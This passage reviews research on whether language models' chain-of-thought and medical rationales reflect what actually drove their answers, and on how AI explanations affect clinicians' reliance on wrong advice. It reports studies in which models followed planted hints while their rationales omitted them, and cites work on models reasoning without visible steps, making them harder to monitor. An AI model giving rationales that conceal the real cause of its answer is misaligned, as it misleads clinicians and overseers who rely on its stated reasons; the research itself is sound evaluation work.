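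Researchers changed a fact in questions given to language models and checked whether each model's chain of thought mentioned the new fact. Across the 11 models whose reasoning they could read, the chain of thought mentioned it in only 10.5% of edits. In 72.9%, the chain of thought didn't mention the new fact and the answer stayed the same. In the remaining 17% or so, the answer changed even though the chain of thought didn't mention the new fact. In one case, the researchers changed a question about preventing "acute mountain sickness" to ask about "chronic mountain sickness", but Llama-3.1-8B still wrote about acute mountain sickness and recommended the same drug.

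A model might process a new fact but leave it out of its chain of thought as irrelevant. Xu and colleagues accept that their count can't detect this, so they ran two further tests. In the first, they cut the chain of thought short, deleted a step, swapped a key word, shuffled the steps or added filler, and had the model continue from there. For 11 of the 14 models, accuracy changed by at most 1.6 percentage points. In the second, they asked nine models to answer without reasoning, and the median difference in accuracy was 0.4 percentage points.

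The second test removes the whole chain, which answers the objection about redundancy between steps because no step is left to stand in for another. Most of these models apparently got the answer from the question and didn't need the chain. Two general-purpose models were exceptions. They did more than ten points worse when they reasoned step by step, so their written reasoning did affect their answers.

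Xu and colleagues are careful to call a chain "decorative", not unfaithful, if it doesn't drive the answer. An unfaithful chain would also misdescribe what did drive the answer.

Larger and newer models vary widely in how often their answers change when part of their written reasoning is removed. When Basu and Chakraborty removed sentences from Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning on 486 medical questions, the answer changed less than 2% of the time. The figure was 24% for OpenAI's o4-mini and 48% for Grok-4 in its reasoning mode. These rates also depended on the task. On film reviews, Grok-4's rate in the same mode fell to 1.4%, while o4-mini's rose to 88%. Results from one task are therefore a poor guide to another, and a general claim that a model "reasons faithfully" doesn't mean much.

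They also report that Kimi-K2.5 solved 96% of maths problems with written steps and 2% without them, while removing any one step changed only about 1% of its answers. The 2% is not credible, so these results do not clearly show that the steps are essential together but individually redundant. Without written steps, the model also scored only 3% at telling positive reviews from negative ones, where guessing would score about 50%. It was probably failing to produce a readable answer, even though the researchers tried three different formats to rule that out.

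### Hints that go unmentioned

Deletion tests examine the reasons that a model states. To find reasons it leaves out, researchers plant one themselves. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a typical design:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Pick one of the wrong options at random.
3. Add a hint that points to it, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it or a line of hidden data that looks like an answer key.
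4. Ask again. If the model switches to the hinted option, the hint very probably caused the switch.
5. Check whether the rationale mentions the hint.

The hint in Afolabi and colleagues' version told the model outright that a particular option was correct. When the hint was wrong, ChatGPT chose the hinted option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 91% to 26%, and Gemini's from 87% to 13%. ChatGPT's and Gemini's rationales never mentioned the hint. Claude's mentioned it in 51 of 100 cases, but Claude followed the wrong hint just as often in those cases as in the others.

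The main concern is that the rationale omits the user's hint, not that the model followed it. The reader sees two to four sentences of clinical argument for an option that the model chose because a user suggested it. The study may slightly overstate how often rationales omit the hint, since it searched for set phrases such as "based on the hint" and would have missed subtler acknowledgements.

In *MedOmni-45°*, Ji, Guo and colleagues used a wider range of hints, some closer to clinical practice. The seven kinds included an appeal to clinical guidelines, a suggestion from the user and a reminder of an answer the model had supposedly given earlier. They tested seven models on 1,804 medical questions, adding each kind of hint to every question twice, pointing to a different option each time. Another language model judged whether each rationale acknowledged the hint, and people checked a sample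 of its judgements.

GPT-4o was the most accurate of the seven models without hints, at 82.8%, but acknowledged the hint only 20% to 30% of the time. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, was less accurate at 78.2% but acknowledged hints up to 84% of the time. Ji and colleagues left o4-mini out of this comparison because it often declined to show its reasoning. Acknowledgment also depended heavily on the kind of hint. When the hint was structured data or the model's own earlier answer, rationales acknowledged it less than 10% of the time on average.

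*Unspoken Hints* (2025) found that, outside medicine, models often used a hint without mentioning it when the hint was just an answer, but were more likely to mention one that took the form of an equation. This is a concern for clinical use, where most hints simply supply an answer. A referral letter gives a suspected diagnosis, a drug list implies one, and a copied note repeats last week's. A tool could adopt any of these diagnoses and then present the clinical findings as its reasons.

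The order of the answer options can also act as a hint. Afolabi and colleagues showed each model three solved examples in which the correct answer was always option B, then asked a question with a different correct option. The models wrongly chose B only 1% or 2% of the time, and Gemini's accuracy was ten points higher than in the neutral version. Older models may be more vulnerable. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell by 38.8 points when Xu and colleagues shuffled the options. Real clinical cases don't have lettered options, so the equivalent would be the order of items in a record or a list of possible diagnoses.

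### Chest X-rays

Moll, Graf and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations*, tested six models that accept both images and text on questions about chest X-rays. They altered the text or the image and examined how the models' explanations changed. Text cues shifted the explanations more than image cues did. On causal attribution, the measure closest to faithfulness, commercial models scored 25.0% and open models 1.4%, even though some of the open models answered just as accurately.

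An automated evaluator produced these scores. In a comparison involving four readers, it agreed well with radiologists on attribution (0.670, where 1 is perfect agreement) but hardly at all on whether an explanation sounded appropriately confident (0.091). Moll and colleagues also found that a model could acknowledge a planted cue and still give an explanation that had little to do with the image.

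A model's answer about an X-ray may not depend on the X-ray. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, swapped each X-ray for one with the opposite correct answer to the same yes-or-no question. A system that relied on the image and read it correctly would have changed every answer. Four of the systems kept about half of their originally correct answers, and another answered "yes" whatever the image was. A medical model that received only the text of the question scored 55.3%, better than two of the systems that also received the X-ray. If a system would have given the same answer with the opposite X-ray, even an accurate description of the X-ray doesn't explain that answer.

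### How doctors and laypeople rated the answers

Afolabi and colleagues also asked people to judge the three commercial models' writing. They took 30 questions from a public forum where people ask doctors for advice and collected one reply per question from each model. Five doctors and ten laypeople rated all 90 replies from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them.

| Rating (average out of 5) | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini Pro 2.5 |
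|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors: logical consistency | 4.10 | 4.06 | 4.02 |
| Doctors: medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Doctors: completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Doctors: potential harm (lower is better) | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Laypeople: trustworthiness | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Laypeople: ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |

The doctors saw clear differences in accuracy and completeness, while the laypeople trusted all three models about equally. For Gemini, the laypeople tended to put more trust in the replies that the doctors considered more accurate (a correlation of 0.47). ChatGPT and Claude showed practically no such relationship. The laypeople found ChatGPT's more accurate and complete replies harder to understand.

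This study was small, and most of the doctors were still in training. The laypeople were about 25 years old on average, and agreement within each group was only moderate. The paper describes the doctors' scores as assessments of faithfulness, but the doctors rated accuracy, completeness and logic, which are aspects of medical soundness. The distinction matters because the doctors rated ChatGPT's replies highest, even though in the other experiments it had the lowest deletion score of the three and never mentioned the hints.

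### Do better prompts or training help?

McMillan and colleagues looked for ways to make explanations more faithful, using a more refined measure than the simple score. They altered each concept in a question, measured how much this changed the model's answers, and compared that with how important the explanation made the concept seem. A score of 1 means the two match perfectly, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they move in opposite directions. They asked each version of a question 25 times, so one chance change in the answer had little effect.

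On MedQA, GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.169 when it reasoned first and 0.063 when it answered first and explained afterwards. This fits the idea that an explanation written after the answer is more likely to merely justify it. But the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, scored higher when it answered first, at 0.418 compared with 0.286. Training the two open models to follow instructions raised their scores from 0.084 to 0.217 and from 0.019 to 0.286.

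These results are all tentative because the researchers used only 20 exam questions. For instance, the 90% confidence interval for the score of 0.217 runs from −0.066 to 0.510, so the true score could indicate no faithfulness or a fair amount. McMillan and colleagues add that the instruction-trained models may have scored higher simply because they wrote tidier answers. The study is best read as a source of ideas for larger studies.

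Asking a model to justify its steps doesn't seem to make it rely on them more. When Basu and Chakraborty told DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step was necessary and what would change without it, the model wrote more steps, but the share that mattered to the answer only rose from 14.1% to 15.4%. They also report that o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which learned to reason through trial and error with rewards, depended on their written steps far more than most other models. But they cite work by Han and colleagues in which rewarding models only for correct answers made their reasoning 10 to 14 points less faithful. This would make sense if the reward didn't depend on the model using the steps it wrote.

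### Patient records and newer models

Nearly all the medical evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, which are short and tidy and always list the correct answer. Jiang and colleagues found no faithfulness test that used free-text records built up over a patient's care, in which a later entry may supersede an earlier one. They also cite research showing that a model's exam results only weakly predict its performance on real cases.

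Patient records could make the results better or worse. Their evidence often conflicts, and in the artificial tasks, conflicting clues made models depend more on individual steps. But hospital notes often repeat facts, so deleting one mention may remove no information.

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, used real clinical text. They gave 95 models 87 tasks in nine languages, such as extracting diagnoses from notes, and compared direct answers with step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning made 82 of the models less accurate. GPT-4o, for example, lost 3.5 points. Losses were smaller when the reasoning stuck to medical concepts that appeared in the record. The study didn't test faithfulness, but its results suggest that written reasoning affects the output more on clinical text than on exam questions, and usually for the worse.

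Another limit is that many of the tests used small open models or systems such as GPT-4o, which developers have since replaced several times. The newest models can do more without visible reasoning. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) recounts the tests behind the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote no working but solved maths problems that take strong students about 40 minutes. Earlier models managed at most 6-minute problems. None of the medical studies described here tested a model of that generation. Such a model's rationales may well be more medically sound than those of older models, but because it can solve harder problems without writing anything down, it has less need to use the reasons it displays.

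## Do explanations make clinicians follow wrong advice more often?

In experiments, clinicians often fail to reject the software's advice when it is wrong, which makes an unfaithful rationale more harmful. Wrong advice makes clinicians less accurate whether or not an explanation comes with it. It is less certain that explanations make this worse. Some formats seem to and others don't, and many of the differences are small enough to be due to chance. But there is little sign that explanations protect clinicians from wrong advice, though regulators hope they will.

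### Separating the advice from the explanation

Suppose a doctor sees a wrong diagnosis with a heatmap and then gets the case wrong. The diagnosis may have misled her, the heatmap may have made it more convincing, or the case may simply have been hard. To tell these apart, researchers need some cases with no advice. In the rest, they have to vary both whether the advice is right and whether a reason accompanies it. They can then measure:

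- the effect of the advice, by comparing bare advice with no advice
- the added effect of the explanation, by comparing the same advice with and without a reason
- the change in confidence, by asking doctors how sure they are of their answers.

Most studies leave out at least one of these comparisons, so it matters which ones each study made.

### Wrong advice on its own

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with a suggested diagnosis, which was right in six cases and wrong in two. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

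Both groups were far more accurate when the advice was right. In the two cases where the advice was wrong, 28% of radiologists got both wrong and another 28% got both right. The other doctors did worse: 42% got both wrong and 17% got both right. Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when it was labelled as coming from an AI, but the label made no significant difference to their accuracy.

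No one in this study worked without advice, so some of these errors would probably have happened anyway. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues with the same limitation. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, each with a suggested grade that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists graded 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded 80% and 20% correctly.

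*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a study of 223 health professionals that measured their accuracy without AI. Wrong AI advice pushed their accuracy significantly below that baseline, which means that it causes errors clinicians would not have made alone.

### Adding a reason

*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) has the design closest to the ideal. In the study, 220 US clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, chose antidepressants for invented patients. Each clinician saw five cases without advice and 12 with a recommendation. A third of the recommendations were wrong. Some recommendations came with no explanation. Others came with a placebo explanation (a statement that the advice was based on the patient's diagnostic codes), four features from the patient's history, or relevant prescribing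 rules, such as favouring sedating drugs for patients with insomnia.

Five experts had scored every drug for every patient as 0, 0.5 or 1. Without advice, clinicians averaged 0.357. With advice, they averaged:

| Explanation shown | Advice right | Advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Four patient features | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

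In this study, wrong advice without an explanation lowered clinicians' scores from 0.357 to 0.298 (95% CI 0.250 to 0.345). Adding a feature list was associated with a further drop to 0.262 (95% CI 0.214 to 0.310), but the two intervals overlap widely, so the further drop could be chance. With prescribing rules, the score was slightly higher than with no explanation, which could also be chance. People often cite the study as proof that explanations worsen over-reliance, because clinicians who saw wrong advice with a feature list scored significantly lower than clinicians with no advice. That comparison combines the effect of the wrong advice with any effect of the feature list.

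The study is much better evidence that explanations failed to offset the harm from wrong advice than that they made clinicians follow it more often. With each of the three kinds of explanation, clinicians given wrong advice still scored lower than they did unaided. Clinicians also ignored a lot of good advice. The simulated AI would have scored 0.667 by itself, but clinicians who saw its recommendations averaged 0.356, the same as without them.

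Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, found that adding an explanation did not increase the effect of the AI's advice. They asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe intravenous fluid and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. Depending on the patient, each doctor saw no suggestion, the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI's suggested doses, or the AI's doses with a list of the factors that mattered most.

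The AI's suggestion alone shifted fluid doses by an average of 90 ml an hour from what doctors prescribed without help, and the suggestion with an explanation shifted them by 85 ml. Vasopressor doses shifted by the same amount with or without the explanation. The suggestion alone may have already persuaded every doctor who was open to persuasion, or the explanation, a list of factors, may have been too basic. Some doctors commented that the factors didn't make physiological sense. The study shows that the explanation didn't make doctors follow the AI more, but it can't show whether they followed bad advice more often, because experts disagree about the right doses in sepsis.

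The kind of explanation can also affect physicians' accuracy. In a 2022 experiment, 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with advice that was right for six and wrong for two. Some saw a box around the part of the image that supposedly led to the diagnosis, while others saw a typical X-ray of the same condition for comparison. When the advice was right, physicians were correct 92.8% of the time with boxes and 85.3% with comparison images. When it was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%, a difference that could easily be chance.

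The boxes also made physicians quicker to adopt the AI's diagnosis, whether it was right or wrong, and they spent about four seconds less on the advice. This is probably the clearest sign in these studies that an explanation can replace checking rather than encourage it. But every physician saw the advice with some explanation, so the experiment can't show whether a box is worse than no explanation.

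The wider literature is similarly mixed. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a 2025 scoping review, compared four commonly studied influences on clinicians. The correctness of the AI's advice and clinicians' existing attitudes toward AI had more consistent effects than explanations did.

### How a better average can hide more errors

An explanation can improve doctors' overall accuracy and still make them worse at catching the AI's mistakes. In this invented example, doctors read 100 scans with an AI that is right about 80 of them and wrong about 20:

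| | AI right (80 scans) | AI wrong (20 scans) | All 100 scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 64 correct (80%) | 10 correct (50%) | 74% correct |
| Advice with explanation | 72 correct (90%) | 7 correct (35%) | 79% correct |

The explanation raises the doctors' average accuracy by five percentage points, but it also raises their error rate from 50% to 65% when the AI is wrong. It simply makes them agree with the AI more often, which improves the average because the AI is usually right.

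The overall change depends on how often the AI is right:

change in accuracy = (p × gain) − ((1 − p) × loss),

where p is the share of cases the AI gets right, the gain is the improvement on those cases, and the loss is the decline on the others. Here that is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 15, or 5 points. The break-even point is an AI that is right 60% of the time. If the same product were right only 55% of the time at another hospital, the explanation would lower accuracy by 1.25 points. This is a realistic worry, given how much performance the COVID-19 networks lost on images from other hospitals.

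An average also gives every mistake the same weight. In the example, the explanation prevents eight errors and causes three. If the eight were false alarms and the three were missed cancers, most patients would not consider that an improvement.

The experiment with boxes and comparison images found a milder version of this pattern. Across all its cases, physicians were correct 75.7% of the time with boxes and 70.7% with comparison images, even though they did slightly worse with boxes when the AI was wrong. Research on AI advice in general has found a similar pattern. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations made participants more willing to agree with the AI but no better at telling good advice from bad. The share of participants' decisions that followed right advice rose from 69.9% to 74.6%, while the share that overrode wrong advice went from 40.0%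 to 37.7%, which was not a significant change.

### Wrong advice from language models

A language model's advice usually comes with fluent reasons, which might make it especially hard to resist. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the most direct test, a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians in the trial had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

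Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those who received errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Each score covers all six cases, so if the errors lowered scores only in the three cases where they appeared, they lowered them there by about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did may have been larger.

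The trial is strong evidence that doctors can be misled by wrong advice even after training. It is weaker evidence about the effect of explanations, because it compared flawed recommendations with sound ones rather than recommendations with and without explanations.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) varied the explanation in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups, and each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from scans and short descriptions. One group had no AI. The other three each saw GPT-4's output in a different format: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with a chain of thought.

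The chain-of-thought group was the most accurate, beating the group without AI by 12.2 percentage points and the group with a bare diagnosis by 7.2. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who saw a chain of thought gave the same wrong diagnosis 30% of the time. Those who saw a bare diagnosis did so 25% to 31% of the time, depending on whether the brief text around it was accurate. These figures give only weak support to Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that seeing the reasoning helped radiologists catch GPT-4's errors.

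Better advice may explain part of the gain. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it wrote a chain of thought, compared with 15 when it gave only a diagnosis. The advantage of the chain of thought remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference, but it was no longer statistically significant when the analysis included only cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format.

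The chain of thought doesn't seem to have made radiologists follow wrong advice more often, which counts against a general claim that explanations increase over-reliance. The ranked list is more worrying, because radiologists adopted its first diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time when that diagnosis was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of other possibilities. But GPT-4 made its mistakes on different cases in different formats, and some of those cases may have been easier to get wrong.

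Other evidence suggests that language models' explanations do increase agreement. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnoses shown, although the explanations contained substantial errors. In an experiment that wasn't specific to medicine, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on language models' answers, whether the answers were right or wrong.

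### When a citation looks supportive

Citations are supposed to be easier to check than a model's own reasoning. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 46 doctors working in dermatology. Each doctor answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each question, they saw a language model's answer and the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could then change their own.

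The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones. When the model was wrong and they had initially been right, they usually kept their own answer (64.6% of the time).

But this figure depended heavily on whether doctors thought the citations supported the model's wrong answer. They kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought no citation supported the wrong one, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did.

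The doctors rated the citations after seeing the model's answer, so those who already found the answer convincing may have read the citations generously. The ratings therefore don't establish that the citations misled them. Every doctor saw citations, so we can't tell how many would have switched without them. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that the result is observational and rests on few cases. Still, in nearly half of these cases the doctor thought the source supported the wrong answer, which it can't truly have done.

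### Confidence is a separate matter

Explanations might also do harm by making doctors surer of wrong answers and less likely to ask a colleague. The evidence for this is weak. In the antidepressant study, average confidence stayed between 3.57 and 3.70 on a five-point scale, whatever the advice or explanation. Clinicians who saw wrong advice with a feature list were the least accurate, but they were exactly as confident as clinicians with no advice.

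In the 2021 X-ray study, doctors often followed wrong advice but felt less confident when they did, so they might still seek a second opinion. Other studies have found that explanations raise confidence or trust. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports that explanations raised both, and that dermatologists trusted the AI slightly more when its reasons overlapped with their own. This makes sense, but it means that plausible explanations can increase trust whether or not they are faithful. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* reviewed seven medical imaging studies and found that four linked explanations to greater trust.

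Measuring doctors' trust and confidence is a poor substitute for measuring what they do. In the sepsis study, doctors' ratings of the explanations' usefulness did not correlate with how closely they followed the AI. A company that surveys its users may therefore learn that they like its explanations but not whether the explanations mislead them.

### Would this happen with real patients?

Nearly all of this evidence comes from vignettes, short written cases that doctors usually read online. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised evidence on language models does too. A doctor reading a vignette can't examine the patient again, wait for another test or ask a nurse what happened overnight. Any of these could reveal that the software is wrong, so vignettes may exaggerate how often doctors miss its errors.

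The lack of consequences probably biases the results in the same direction. Jacobs and colleagues gave participants a $20 gift card, and nobody was hurt if they chose the wrong drug. Doctors may be more careful with real patients, but they also have less time to check the advice. The physicians in Pakistan had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case, which doctors in an emergency department rarely have.

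The advice in these experiments was also wrong unusually often, in a quarter of cases in the X-ray studies and in half of them for the physicians who received flawed recommendations in Pakistan. The finding that doctors follow wrong advice still holds, but the overall loss of accuracy can't be applied to a product that is wrong 5% of the time. More reliable software might make each error harder to catch, since doctors would get used to agreeing with it.

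Small samples are the biggest problem in studying whether explanations make clinicians follow wrong advice more often. Even a study with 220 participants may show each one only one or two wrong recommendations with a given explanation. A modest increase in over-reliance could easily go undetected, so a result that isn't statistically significant should not reassure a regulator much.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients that compared the clinical notes of doctors who had help from a chatbot with those of doctors who didn't. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, which suggests that doctors weren't copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale. But a test for general patterns could miss a few cases in which a doctor followed a wrong suggestion.

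Another objection is that many of these explanations didn't describe the reasoning of an actual model. In the antidepressant study, the researchers invented the AI's outputs, and in the 2022 X-ray experiment, three radiologists produced the boxes by hand. The studies therefore measure how doctors react to a displayed reason, and one that accurately described a model's reasoning might help them more. But accuracy might not be enough, since *Fool Me Once?* (2024) found that even correct explanations can mislead users into accepting wrong advice.

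### Where explanations helped, and whom

Explanations helped most clearly when the advice was right. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave 222 physicians only correct advice, with or without a mark showing where the problem was on the X-ray. The marks improved the accuracy of doctors in internal and emergency medicine by 5.7%, bringing them level with radiologists. Radiologists improved by 3.4%, which could be chance, although the marks seemed to help them considerably on the hardest case. Confidence hardly changed in either group.

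In the experiment with boxes and comparison images, expertise also affected whether boxes helped. When the advice was right, boxes helped non-radiologists only if the AI displayed high confidence, and radiologists only if it displayed low confidence. Perhaps non-radiologists needed to see high confidence before they would act on a box, whereas radiologists could use one to check a low-confidence suggestion.

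Specialists can benefit too, especially when they are looking for something in an image. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. Those given AI explanations scored 83.8% on balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to patients with and without lesions, while those given unexplained AI advice scored 79.1%. Both groups detected 90.4% of the disease, so the gain came from fewer false alarms. A radiologist who sees which spot the AI flagged can look at it and decide that it is only a blood vessel, and for that purpose the explanation mainly has to point to the right place.

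Some studies find that clinicians are more accurate with an explained AI but can't show that the explanation helped. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, Gomez, Smith and colleagues (2024) found that 121 telehealth providers identified strep throat more accurately with an explained AI than with a standard checklist. Nobody used the AI without an explanation, so the study couldn't isolate the explanation's effect. The AI was also right every time, so the study couldn't test whether providers would follow wrong advice. The providers trusted the AI less than the checklist and asked for more confirmatory tests when using it, which is a sensible precaution with an unfamiliar tool.

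Non-specialists are a manufacturer's obvious market for explained advice because they have the most to gain when it is right, but they are also the most at risk of being misled when it is wrong. The doctors who benefited most from marked X-rays in the 2023 study came from the same specialties as those who most often followed wrong advice in the 2021 study.

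## Can clinicians tell when an explanation is faulty?

Clinicians often miss faulty explanations, even ones that should look odd to anyone with medical training. In a US experiment with 457 clinicians, heatmaps that highlighted the wrong part of the body did little to keep the accompanying bad advice from misleading them. A medically sound reason that doesn't reflect how the software reached its advice should be even harder to catch, and none of the experiments described here tests whether clinicians can do so. This is a problem for any rule that relies on clinicians to review the software's reasons.

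### Heatmaps that gave a bad model away

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, showed hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can no longer keep oxygen or carbon dioxide at safe levels. Each case included symptoms, examination findings, lab results and a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease separately as possible causes.

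Each clinician diagnosed two cases without AI and then six with an AI's estimates. In three of the six, the estimates came from a reasonably accurate model. In the other three, they came from a model the researchers had deliberately biased, for example by making it rate pneumonia as likely in patients aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians saw only the estimates, and the rest also saw heatmaps.

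University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biased heatmaps, which came from a model that the researchers had trained to predict age and then presented as a pneumonia detector. The heatmap highlighted the bones, whose density falls with age, instead of the lungs. So it was at least roughly faithful to the model, and it gave clinicians a good reason to ignore the model's estimate.

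Without AI, 73.0% of the clinicians' judgements were correct. With it, the results were:

| Model | Estimates only | Estimates with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9% (+2.9 points) | 77.4% (+4.4 points) |
| Biased | 61.7% (−11.3 points) | 63.9% (−9.1 points) |

The heatmaps did not restore the accuracy that clinicians lost with the biased model. Clinicians who saw them were 2.3 percentage points more accurate than those who didn't, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the heatmaps may have recovered more than half of the lost accuracy or none of it. They are very unlikely to have recovered all of it, because accuracy with the heatmaps was still clearly below what clinicians achieved alone.

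Most of the damage came from clinicians diagnosing diseases that the patients didn't have, according to The Hospitalist. Jabbour told the magazine that the team had made the faulty heatmaps obvious and expected participants to notice them.

The study surveyed fairly young clinicians online (median age 34), and radiologists might have read the heatmaps better. A heatmap also shows only a location, so a busy doctor could take colour over a collarbone for noise and not realise that it reflected the patient's age. A sentence naming the patient's age would have been clearer, but some clinicians might have accepted that too, because age does raise the risk of pneumonia.

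Cecil, Lermer and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, ran five experiments in which 1,403 students and human-resources staff screened CVs. In one, some participants saw a clearer explanation, a chart of how fully the candidate met each hiring criterion, which they could check against the CV. The charts did not significantly reduce reliance on wrong advice. Participants in that experiment were right 76.9% of the time when the AI's advice was right and 63.0% when it was wrong.

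### Shuffled reasons for an insulin dose

Jabbour and colleagues showed clinicians roughly accurate visual explanations of a bad model. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) instead paired a working model with nonsensical explanations.

The model recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes, and a Shanghai hospital deployed it in December 2022. Doctors can open a list of the ten items that supposedly mattered most, such as an earlier dose or a blood sugar reading. In the main study, eight doctors set doses for 40 cases. On average, their doses differed from an expert panel's by 1.14 units when they worked alone, 1.01 when they saw the AI's dose, and 0.89 when they also saw the list. The improvement from adding the list was not statistically significant.

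For ten cases, the researchers then shuffled the lists so that each item appeared with another item's contribution. Experts confirmed that none of the results made medical sense, and nobody told the doctors about the shuffling. The AI's benefit shrank and in some cases reversed, and junior doctors were the most affected.

The study had only eight doctors and ten cases, and every doctor went through the stages in the same order. The outcome measure is also hard to interpret, because it combines the accuracy of the dose with the doctor's confidence. A doctor who spotted a nonsensical explanation and became less confident would score lower, but so would a doctor who was misled by it. So the study suggests that bad explanations can reduce the benefit of good advice, but it can't show whether the doctors noticed that the explanations were bad.

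The unshuffled explanations raise a different problem, because experts can rate them as more correct even when the dosing model hasn't changed. The software produces them by fitting a formula to the model's outputs on altered versions of the patient's record. He and colleagues added penalties for any contribution that contradicted medical knowledge, which changed the explanations but not the dosing model, and experts then judged 74.3% of the listed items fully correct, up from 52.5%.

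In one case, a patient's lunchtime insulin had fallen from 6 units to 3 the day before, and his blood sugar after lunch had risen. In the original explanation, this combination counted as a reason for a lower dose, which is medically backwards. With the penalties, it counted as a reason for a higher dose. The original explanation may have been inaccurate. But if the model was lowering the dose for that reason, the original explanation had exposed a fault that the corrected one hid.

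### Written explanations of skin conditions

DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (August 2026) reported that laypeople found an AI's explanations of skin conditions convincing even when the explanations were "intentionally low quality". The underlying study appeared in *Nature Medicine* the same month. An earlier version, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), describes how the explanations were produced. The language model GPT-4V wrote each one in a single attempt and three dermatologists graded them afterwards, but nobody made any of them bad on purpose.

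Whatever their grade, all of these explanations had a more basic fault, because GPT-4V wrote them without access to the workings of the separate image classifier that made the diagnoses. The researchers gave GPT-4V each photograph and the classifier's diagnosis, right or wrong, and asked for the reasons behind it. GPT-4V could therefore only write reasons that might justify the diagnosis.

In the first experiment, 623 laypeople each looked at 12 photographs and decided whether they showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten and wrong about two. Its help changed their accuracy by the following number of percentage points:

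| Shown with the AI's diagnosis | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

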